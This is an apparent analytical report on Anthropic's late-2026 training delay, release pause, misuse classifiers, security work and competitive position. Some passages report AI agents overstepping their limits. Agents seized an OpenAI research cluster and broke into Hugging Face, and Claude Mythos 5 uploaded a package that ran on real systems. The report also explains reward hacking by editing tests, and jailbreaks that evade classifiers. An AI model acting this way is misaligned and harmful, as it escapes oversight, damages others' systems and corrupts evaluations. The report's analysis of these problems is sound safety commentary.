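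CNN led with the other measure. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused general release so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development. The story correctly described a pause in releases, but it gave a broader reason than Amodei did in the essay, where he tied the pause specifically to the classifiers.

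CyberScoop treated the two as one. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and limiting its use by employees, and that this gave researchers six more weeks to develop protections. That combines three of the measures and applies them to one model. The article also applies the possible extension in January to the public release, but Amodei was writing about pretraining. Its own quotation from Amodei shows the mistake, because he distinguishes the general release of "new frontier models" from the internal deployment of "a frontier model". Neither of those sentences mentions six weeks.

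In Fortune, Nolan wrote that Anthropic was "pumping the brakes on the release of its next AI model", but correctly reported in the next sentence that the company had pushed back training. *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), on the news-summary site AIAIAI.FYI, also confused release with training. It cited only a Bloomberg report, stated that Anthropic had put off releasing its next model, and based business advice on that claim, telling software teams to expect the next release later and investors that the company had delayed a launch.

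Those teams may well have to wait longer, because Anthropic has pushed back launches. Amodei gave no date for the held models, but someone who believed the merged version would expect one to appear around 11 January, six weeks after the essay.

### Whether an incident caused the delay

Amodei wrote that the pretraining delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". He therefore also denies that Anthropic was acting on credible but unconfirmed signs of an incident, such as a theft or an escape.

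*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had linked its previous pause, a summer suspension of some training, to the incidents it disclosed in July. The November denial is somewhat more believable because the company had recently admitted to such a cause. Anthropic had also been a listed company for eleven days when it issued the denial, and a false statement about the reason for a major delay could expose it to shareholder claims.

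The denial covers only what led Anthropic to delay pretraining. The summer's break-ins could still have changed the company's idea of what was safe enough, and they almost certainly did, since in September Amodei had cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

The denial also does not cover the other measures. Amodei wrote in the passage about pretraining that no incident was behind "this delay". He attributed the release pause to the shortcomings of the classifiers. He gave no reason for the limit on internal deployment, and something that testers saw in the model could have prompted it.

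### The encryption rumours

Rumours over the weekend had given people a particular reason to ask about an incident that Monday. Nolan reported that rumours of a major Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption had spread in the AI industry and alarmed many people about the security of the internet. Anthropic had not confirmed them when the essay appeared, and some experts thought they were overblown or based on mistaken information. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* traced the fears to a cryptic link from a few days before.

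Later the same day, Anthropic published research that seemed to explain the rumours. It was already 1 December in Europe when some reports appeared. The papers are about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one would break much of today's encryption. Cryptographers expect lattice problems to remain hard even for quantum computers, so they have built new "post-quantum" standards on them.

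Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack these problems. *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that the result concerns two standards: ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Anthropic had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat to widely used systems. A cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". Experts who spoke to the Financial Times called the necessary computing power "galactic", according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a comparison of the news coverage. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that the work weakened the mathematics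 behind the two standards only slightly.

Outside experts had known of the results for some time. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026) reported that a new Cryptography Incident Review Group had discussed them in November at an invitation-only meeting at MIT. A meeting like that could easily start rumours.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reported that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies had joined the call. This suggested that the rumours were not just an exaggerated version of the lattice papers, as they had seemed to be for a few days. The papers concerned a small theoretical weakness in the new standards, which would have been an odd reason to hurry everyone towards them.

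A joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December gave a better explanation. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that in recent months researchers at the two companies, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards, so moving to those standards helps. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, which referred to them in its announcement of 2 December. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

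There was more truth in the rumours than the lattice papers suggested. Anthropic's models had found flaws in cryptography that people rely on now, and the company very probably knew about them when Amodei published his essay. This does not contradict his denial of a safety or security incident, because few people would use that term for a model finding a mathematical weakness during a planned test. The model had not escaped, attacked anyone or leaked.

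It could still have influenced the decision to delay. A model that can find such weaknesses would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which is a good reason to improve security for the next model's weights before they exist. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on LessWrong, argued similarly on the day of the essay, before the joint statement, that progress in hacking and cryptography strengthened the case for keeping China from stealing weights. But Anthropic had been working to secure its weights since April, and cryptography does not explain why it also wanted time for alignment.

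The discovery fits the release pause more closely. Unreleased models found the weaknesses, and Anthropic is holding unreleased models back because its filters are not good enough for more capable ones. A company that had just seen a model find flaws in internet cryptography would want to be very sure of its filters before releasing such a model. Anthropic has not publicly linked the two, and the models that found the flaws may not be the ones it is holding back.

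## The staff moved to safety work and what they are to do

Anthropic has been moving staff to safety and security work so that it can use the time provided by the pretraining delay and the release pause. It moved dozens of technical employees in the months before the announcement, and at the end of November it was moving more than 100 others. According to Constantin, they include several of the most senior people responsible for making its models more capable.

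Both groups came mainly from three teams. The pretraining and reinforcement learning teams run the main stages of training, and the inference team works on running finished models for users quickly and cheaply. The staff are going to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so many of them will repair and build things as well as assess risks.

The first group will stay in its new work "for the indefinite future", according to Rojas, which does not necessarily mean permanently. Neither he nor Nolan reports the same of the larger group. Neither reporter gives the size of the three teams, so it is hard to tell what share of its model-building capacity Anthropic has given up.

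How soon the new arrivals become useful probably depends on the job. An engineer who was writing reinforcement learning tasks last month can start repairing them straight away, but someone who has spent years on pretraining may need months to get good at defending a network.

### Securing the next model's weights

An outside hacker or an employee can steal a company's model weights. Since the summer, companies have also had to worry about their own models, because OpenAI's agents took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

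Part of the security work is finding and fixing flaws in Anthropic's internal systems, more than 18,000 so far. Attackers often combine several flaws, as the agents did at Hugging Face, so fixing many small ones can help even if none would have given an attacker access to the model weights on its own.

Anthropic counts its internal security issues separately from the flaws it finds in other people's software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports both counts. The second covers 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of them, about one in eight. Anthropic can order repairs to its own systems, but it has to wait for each open-source project's maintainers to fix theirs.

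AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) lists relying less on outside software among the aims of the delay. There is good reason to do this, because most software is built partly from packages that other people wrote, and a malicious change to one package can reach everyone who installs it. Claude Mythos 5 showed this in July, when a package it uploaded ran on 15 real systems. If Anthropic writes its own replacement for a package, it controls who can change the code and can fix flaws immediately. But the replacement will have new flaws, and fewer outsiders will be looking for them. Anthropic would probably do best to start with the software closest to the model weights.

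The company has also introduced restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, EconoTimes reported. A cluster is a large group of linked computers. If few people and programs can reach the cluster that holds a sensitive model, an attacker who breaks into the rest of the company's network still faces another barrier. The delay makes it easier to move to these clusters, because switching clusters in the middle of a training run would be disruptive.

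Most teams needed two or three months to meet their targets in the security drive that Anthropic began in April, which is the best guide to how long this work takes. The delay is shorter, but Anthropic can now build on that earlier work. Six weeks is probably enough to prepare a restricted cluster and fix the worst known flaws, but not to replace much outside software.

Some of the work can be finished after pretraining starts, because the weights are worth little early in the run. The risk is that there will be less pressure to finish it once the run has started.

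### Cleaning the training data and tasks

A model learns to imitate its pretraining data, which may include examples of AI models behaving badly. Anthropic trains on public web pages, which now include detailed accounts of the summer's break-ins. It also trains on text generated by other models, which may contain the same shortcuts and excuses. A model trained on many examples of an AI concluding that its surroundings are fake could become more likely to reason that way.

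Pretraining data contains too much text for people to read, so developers filter it with automatic programs, which miss some harmful material and delete some useful material. Filtering has the firmest deadline of any alignment work because it must be done before pretraining starts. Six weeks is enough time to filter the data again, but it may not be enough to find out whether the filter made a difference. To do that, researchers would have to train smaller models on the old and new data and compare how they behave.

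Reinforcement learning tasks go wrong in a different way, by rewarding cheating. For example, a model might be told to repair a program and scored by how many automatic tests the program then passes. If the model can edit the tests, it can get full marks without repairing anything. Training then reinforces the cheating, and the model may try something similar elsewhere. Staff have to notice the problem before they can protect the tests, change the scoring or throw the task away.

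Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings even after the clean-up in the spring, which suggests that problems are hard to notice. The staff now arriving from the reinforcement learning team know the tasks well, which should speed up the work, but some of them will check tasks that they or their close colleagues wrote.

These repairs can continue during pretraining, so their real deadline is probably weeks or months after January.

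Repairing tasks is also a much smaller problem than working out how to align far more capable models. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied in September that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A hundred people, most of them new to the subject, are unlikely to produce a plan by January, even with six extra weeks.

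In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Amodei's strategy makes sense only if "operational excellence" and moderate caution can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for future systems.

Most of the work described so far is operational excellence of this kind. It deals with faults Anthropic has already seen, and it should make the next model safer than it would have been in November. It does less about faults that might first appear in a more capable model, which are the ones that worry Mowshowitz.

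### How Anthropic judges its misuse classifiers

The staff who work on misuse classifiers do not have a January deadline, because their work bears on the open-ended release pause.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes real operations of the kind these staff are trying to stop. The company disrupted them between December 2025 and August 2026, and they included hacking, fraud, weapons development and biological misuse. All but one involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. Fable's stronger filters may have kept such people away, but the model had been available to the public for less than three months of that period.

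Developers judge a classifier by the harmful requests it misses (false negatives) and the harmless ones it blocks (false positives). They also have to test how well it holds up against jailbreaks, attempts to trick it by, for example, disguising a dangerous task as ordinary research.

Even small error rates matter at Anthropic's scale. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose users send 10 million requests in a day and 1,000 of them are harmful.

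| Illustrative setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: misses 1% of harmful requests, blocks 1% of harmless ones | 10 | About 100,000 |
| Stricter: misses 0.2% of harmful requests, blocks 5% of harmless ones | 2 | About 500,000 |

On the looser setting, about 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. The stricter setting stops eight more harmful requests a day but also blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones. Anthropic needs a better classifier to reduce both kinds of mistake.

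Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company therefore also needs monitoring that detects repeated attempts and blocks the account.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company improved one classifier. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, so even people's questions about their own lab results could be sent to a weaker model. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

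That is a large improvement for users, but it is little evidence about safety. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. It did not publish the share of such requests that the classifier missed. In the example above, a classifier could miss two harmful requests a day, or fifty, and still "generally trigger".

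Harmful and useful biology can look the same, which is part of the difficulty. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about such a toxin, on its own, gives a classifier little evidence of why the person is asking. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

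In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 with such a broad filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by "weeks or months". By November, it had decided to delay its next model instead. Amodei did not say which classifiers fell short, but a broad filter would disrupt far more legitimate work in cybersecurity than in biology, because so many customers use Claude to write software. The problem could also be jailbreaks, which a broader filter does not necessarily stop.

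The August estimate is the best guide to how long the current work will take. Loosening one biology filter took several weeks. Catching more attacks without blocking more ordinary work is harder, so it could easily take months, even with more staff.

### 133 million exchanges without a biological weapons filter

In its August 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic admitted that it had run contractor chats with its bioweapon classifiers switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered this the most serious matter in the document, although most coverage led with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

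From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers and talk to it for training. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside suppliers had vetted them, often poorly. Anthropic wrote that before April someone who wanted to do harm could probably have got a job with one of these suppliers.

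The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of the requests the classifiers should have caught, and the failure continued for eleven months without raising an alarm.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. These numbers are reassuringly small for 133 million exchanges. But like any classifier, the model could have missed a skilled attacker who made the questions look like ordinary research.

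Error rates would not have revealed this problem, because the classifiers may have worked perfectly wherever they were running. To prevent a repeat, staff need to list every route by which someone can reach a model and regularly send test requests through each one. Six weeks should be plenty for a first round. This is one of the simpler improvements Anthropic could make before it ends the release pause, and outsiders could easily check it.

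### What the embedded evaluators can see

More is known about METR's access than about any other outside group's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The team has six researchers, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

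METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Readers of METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), cannot see most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is sensible for a company that wants the field to slow down, but it is also convenient because Anthropic has competitors. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove anything that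 was not public, which is broader than the categories it described in October.

METR has used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

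Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Those safeguards could include the classifiers behind the release pause. SecureBio would be a natural choice to test the biology filters.

Accenture's independence is less clear than METR's. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for their work.

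The evaluators could use their access to answer many of the questions Amodei left open, including how many training tasks are still flawed, how serious the 18,000 security issues were and how many harmful requests the classifiers miss. But Anthropic has not announced that any evaluator will judge whether the work is done by January.

METR could still publish its own opinion, but perhaps not in time. Its review of the August Risk Report appeared twelve weeks after the report. If a review of Anthropic's readiness took as long, it would have to start by early December to be published before the end of February. Pretraining could already be well under way by then.

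## What the measures do to Anthropic's release dates

In the year before the announcement, Anthropic publicly released a new top model about every six weeks. The table below leaves out its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models.

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Days since the last general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | All customers | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | All customers | 73 |
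| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | – |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | All customers | 70 |
| Between 16 April and 9 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | All customers | Under 54 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | All customers | Under 54 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | All customers | 45 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | All customers | 39 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | All customers | 21 |
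| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | All customers | 48 |

Anthropic made nine releases in the 350 days from Opus 4.5, announced in its *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), to Fable 5.2, an average of 44 days apart. Releases became more frequent during the year. Customers waited more than ten weeks for Opus 4.6, whose launch post appears in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic introduces the Claude Opus 4.6 model* (2026), but the median gap since Fable 5 has been six weeks.

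Amodei's first call for pacing, on 12 September, did not visibly slow releases. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described it as the company's first release since that call.

Many of these models were upgrades to something customers already had. Opus 5.5 roughly matches Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Anthropic marketed Fable 5.1 as better at coding and cheaper to use, according to Boero's *Anthropic dévoile Claude Fable 5.1 et Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 then cut the price per word by a fifth and produced text up to 30% faster.

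Anthropic can make upgrades like these without a new pretraining run. Fable 5.2's newest knowledge dates from June 2026, according to TrustList's directory entry *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.1's dates from the same month, so the two versions probably share a pretraining run and differ in their later training. If so, the pretraining delay would not stop Anthropic from making another upgrade this winter, though the release pause could still stop it from selling one.

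### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June

The US government caused the worst disruption to Anthropic's releases in 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Department of Commerce placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

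Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a notice in Claude's standing instructions that Willison (2026) published on his blog. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

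Customers had gone 19 days without Fable 5. The next top model, Opus 5, still arrived quickly, on 24 July (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*). But the withdrawal had made some people wary. Vonk (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache* that the question about Fable had become "whether you dared build on it".

The delay leaves Anthropic's current models available, as Rojas reported, and the company has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. The November measures therefore make businesses wait longer for new models without taking away the ones they already use. Losing a model is usually worse for a business than a longer wait, because software built on the model stops working.

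### Launches that have slipped

Amodei did not say which launches the pause had delayed, but the record contains some hints about what customers might otherwise have had.

At the median pace since June, the next top model would have been due around 21 December, so from timing alone, customers in early December had no reason to think it was late.

An Opus model is a reasonable guess for one of the delayed launches. Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, and a successor after another 60 days would have arrived around 21 November, shortly before Amodei disclosed the pause. Successive Fable versions came 84 and 69 days apart, and similar gaps would put the next one between mid-January and the start of February. But one or two intervals are weak evidence, and Anthropic may not have planned to repeat them.

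### The later of two dates

A new model can reach the public once Anthropic has trained and tested it and once the misuse classifiers are good enough for a model of that ability. The launch date is the later of these two dates:

launch date = max(date the model is ready, date the classifiers pass)

The pretraining delay moves only the date the model is ready. The release pause is Anthropic's decision to wait for the classifiers.

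The dates in this table are invented to show how the delay and the pause interact. In this example, the next-generation model would have been ready on 1 May 2027 if Anthropic had started pretraining in November. A six-week delay would make it ready on 12 June.

| Invented case | Model ready, with the delay | Classifiers pass | Launch without the delay | Launch with the delay | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
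| Classifiers finished early | 12 June | 1 March | 1 May | 12 June | 6 weeks |
| Classifiers finished early, and research recovers two weeks | 29 May | 1 March | 1 May | 29 May | 4 weeks |
| Classifiers finished between the two ready dates | 12 June | 22 May | 22 May | 12 June | 3 weeks |
| Classifiers finished late | 12 June | 1 July | 1 July | 1 July | None |

Research during the delay can recover lost time because pretraining has not started. Suppose Anthropic had planned a 12-week run, and in the extra six weeks its researchers find a method that needs a sixth less computing. The same computers could then produce an equally good model in ten weeks. Anthropic could instead keep the run at 12 weeks, and customers would wait the full six weeks longer but get a better model.

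If the classifiers are late, the pretraining delay does not postpone the release for customers. Without the delay, the model would have been finished on 1 May but held until its classifiers were ready on 1 July.

Only the classifiers affect when Anthropic can release a model it has already trained. If a model was ready on 20 November and the classifiers pass on 15 February, customers get it about twelve weeks late. Moving the start of the next model's pretraining would not change that delay.

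Anthropic also has some control over when the classifiers pass, because it can make a weak classifier block more requests, as it did in June to launch Fable 5 quickly. It was still doing this in September, when it described "a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" in the Opus 5.5 system card while it worked on blocking fewer harmless requests.

Until November, Anthropic mostly let its classifiers block more so that launches could go ahead. The main exception was Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, the first model of that class with filters Anthropic considered strong enough. The November pause suggests that blocking more was no longer enough, or that it would have stopped too much ordinary work.

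The standard for classifiers rises with a model's abilities, so classifiers that are good enough for the models Anthropic is holding now may not be good enough for the next generation. Anthropic will have months to improve them while it trains that generation. If the current work takes weeks or months, as similar work did in the summer, the classifiers will probably be ready before the next generation is. In that case, the release pause would determine what customers get this winter, and the next generation's launch, later in 2027, would be pushed back by most of the six weeks.

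A restricted release to selected organisations does not fit the rule, because it need not wait for the public classifiers. The government can also stop a launch after both dates have passed, as it did in June. Constellation Research thought the biggest lesson from June was that the United States had no set process for approving frontier models.

### The waiting period and the smaller teams

The 14-day waiting period does not directly postpone any launch. Anthropic can keep testing a new model during the two weeks, or even release it. The wait affects later models because researchers have to keep using an older model to build them.

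How much time researchers lose by waiting depends on how much the new model would have sped up their work. Suppose it would make research 5% faster than the old one does. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take about 13 days and 8 hours with the new one, so researchers would lose about 16 hours in a 14-day wait. If the new model made research 50% faster, they would lose nearly five days.

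Recent steps seem closer in size to the small step. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be as good as Mythos 5.1 at AI research, or slightly better. Anthropic's internal measures in September did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for any sustained period. If models keep improving in steps of that size, one waiting period will hardly affect the next launch date.

In June, the export controls cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models at the time, and Opus 5 still came out less than four weeks after the controls ended. This is weak evidence that losing access to new models doesn't delay releases much, because other staff could presumably keep using them and Opus 5 was probably well advanced by then.

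The staff transfers could affect both dates in the rule. Moving engineers from pretraining to safeguards should make the classifiers ready sooner but delay later models. The transfers can only bring forward the launch of a model that is already trained and held up by its classifiers, but they could make the next generation's launch either earlier or later.

The effects of smaller teams might appear first in upgrades. If Fable 5.2 was built mainly through later training, as its knowledge date suggests, its successors will need many of the same reinforcement learning specialists who are now repairing tasks or working on monitoring. Some of that repair work will still improve new models. With fewer engineers on the inference team, price cuts could get smaller even if launches stay on schedule.

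AI now does part of the work in all these teams, which should reduce the effect of the loss. Estimating that effect in weeks would require knowing how many people remain in the teams.

### How six weeks can become two or three days

On 1 December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published estimates of how much the measures would slow AI development. The estimates concern when AI will gain certain capabilities, whether or not a company has released the model that has them.

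The group uses two milestones. One is an AI as good as the best human researchers at AI research, which would fully automate that research. The other is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median delays for a waiting period:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as in Anthropic's trial | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
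| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

For the six-week pretraining delay, the median is only two to three days, measured by the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

The figure is small mainly because research continues during the delay, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) pointed out. The computers reserved for the big run can also do other work in the meantime. The January run will benefit from this work, so its model should be closer to what the company would have had by then anyway. Later training runs don't have to be delayed.

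The company does lose the new model's help. If the model arrives six weeks late, researchers spend 42 more days working with its predecessor. By the same arithmetic as for the waiting period, a loss of two to three days would be expected if the new model made research 5% to 8% faster. This calculation only helps make sense of the estimate, and the group's forecasting model is more complicated.

The group thinks two to three days is slightly too low. One plausible reason is that some methods work on small models but fail on big ones, and researchers find that out only by training a big one. Another is that reinforcement learning on the new model cannot begin until there are pretrained weights. A forecast that treats progress as a smooth curve would tend to miss such hold-ups.

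A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies repeatedly, and it matters more as AI progress speeds up. With a 14-day wait, a company that has a better model every six weeks does a third of its research with an outdated one, and the share rises to two thirds if a better model arrives every three weeks. This may be why the estimated delay roughly doubles between the two milestones.

The estimates for waiting periods depend on generous assumptions. For the 60 to 90 days, the group assumed that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. For the 14-day figures, it assumed that the wait stays in force while AI takes over AI research. Anthropic has promised only an experimental wait for models that advance the frontier, so it could improve a model in many small steps without triggering the wait. The trial's real effect is therefore likely to be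 less than two weeks.

Lifland also warns that the figures for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain and come from the middle of wide ranges. The group's past revisions give an idea of how wide those ranges are. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because of lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point. The estimate for the pretraining delay is also sensitive to this speedup, because the more a new model helps researchers, the more they lose by getting it late.

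Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial" seems hard to reconcile with two or three days, partly because the two measure different things. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei compared the six weeks with a race in which American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Against a three-month lead, a six-week delay is a serious loss for Anthropic, but it may barely change when the world gets dangerous AI.

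Amodei and the forecasters also seem to disagree about how much of the lost time research can recover. Amodei expects to make up some of the delay, "but far from all". The forecasters' estimate of two to three days lost out of 42 would mean recovering more than 90% of it. Amodei knows Anthropic's research plans, which the forecasters do not, but he also has an interest in making the sacrifice look large.

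A low estimate does not necessarily undermine the delay's stated purpose, which was to improve security and alignment before the new model exists. Staff get the full six weeks for that work even if AI capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would have. If the forecasters are right, the delay sacrificed little, and Anthropic could reasonably take more time in January if the work is not finished.

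## What the measures cost or gain Anthropic against its rivals

Amodei judged the pretraining delay against the gaps between competitors. He wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Europa Press' *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026) quotes the full sentence in Spanish.

Because the delay could be almost nine weeks instead of six, the table shows 61 days as well as 42.

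| Size of the lead | Share used up by a 42-day delay | Share used up by a 61-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 69% | 100% |
| 3 months | 46% | 67% |
| 6 months | 23% | 33% |
| 12 months | 12% | 17% |

The six-week delay could use up half or more of a typical lead over another US company, and between an eighth and a quarter of a typical lead over a Chinese one. These shares assume that rivals continue at full speed and that Anthropic's research recovers none of the lost time, so the actual loss should be smaller.

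### How close the competitors are

Independent tests suggest that the leading US companies may be even closer than "a few months". In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced Google's latest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026). Its November post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), placed GPT-6.2 Astra second on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. When three companies release top models within weeks of one another, a six-week delay can be enough for a company with a small lead to fall slightly behind.

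The ranking also depends on what Artificial Analysis is testing. One of its tests measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, and Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%. A customer who cares most about avoiding made-up facts already has a reason to choose Google, regardless of when Anthropic starts its next training run.

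METR's November figures give a rough sense of how far a six-week delay would set a company back. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. On that trend, a company six weeks behind would have a model that manages tasks of about 21 hours when its rival's manages 27. Customers with long, difficult jobs would notice the difference, but many others probably would not.

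There is less evidence on the Chinese side of Amodei's estimate. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and on 4 November published its weights for anyone to download. Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December it led all such open-weight models on another Artificial Analysis index. It is still some months behind the best American models, which fits Amodei's range but doesn't show which end is right. Chinese models are improving quickly, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on one hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33%, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the new model's training.

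Amazon launched a rival model the day after Amodei's essay. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo therefore cost about an eighth as much per task passed. It threatens Anthropic's prices more than its technical lead, and starting pretraining earlier would not have removed that threat.

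The release pause is already holding up launches, so it exposes Anthropic to competition sooner than the pretraining delay does. If OpenAI or Google releases a model clearly better than Fable 5.2 this winter, Anthropic may have a competing model ready that it has decided not to sell. It could still offer that model to selected organisations, which would protect some of its most valuable business.

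Rivals may also speed up while Anthropic waits. Constantin noted that Google DeepMind, the day before Amodei's essay, had attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving AI. If that help is growing, a competitor could gain more in six weeks this winter than it would have a year ago.

### The listing and the share price

Anthropic's shares had been trading for only a week and a half when Amodei published. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $81 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. It had marketed them at $70 to $78, according to Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026). A private sale of shares brought the total raised to $119.5 billion.

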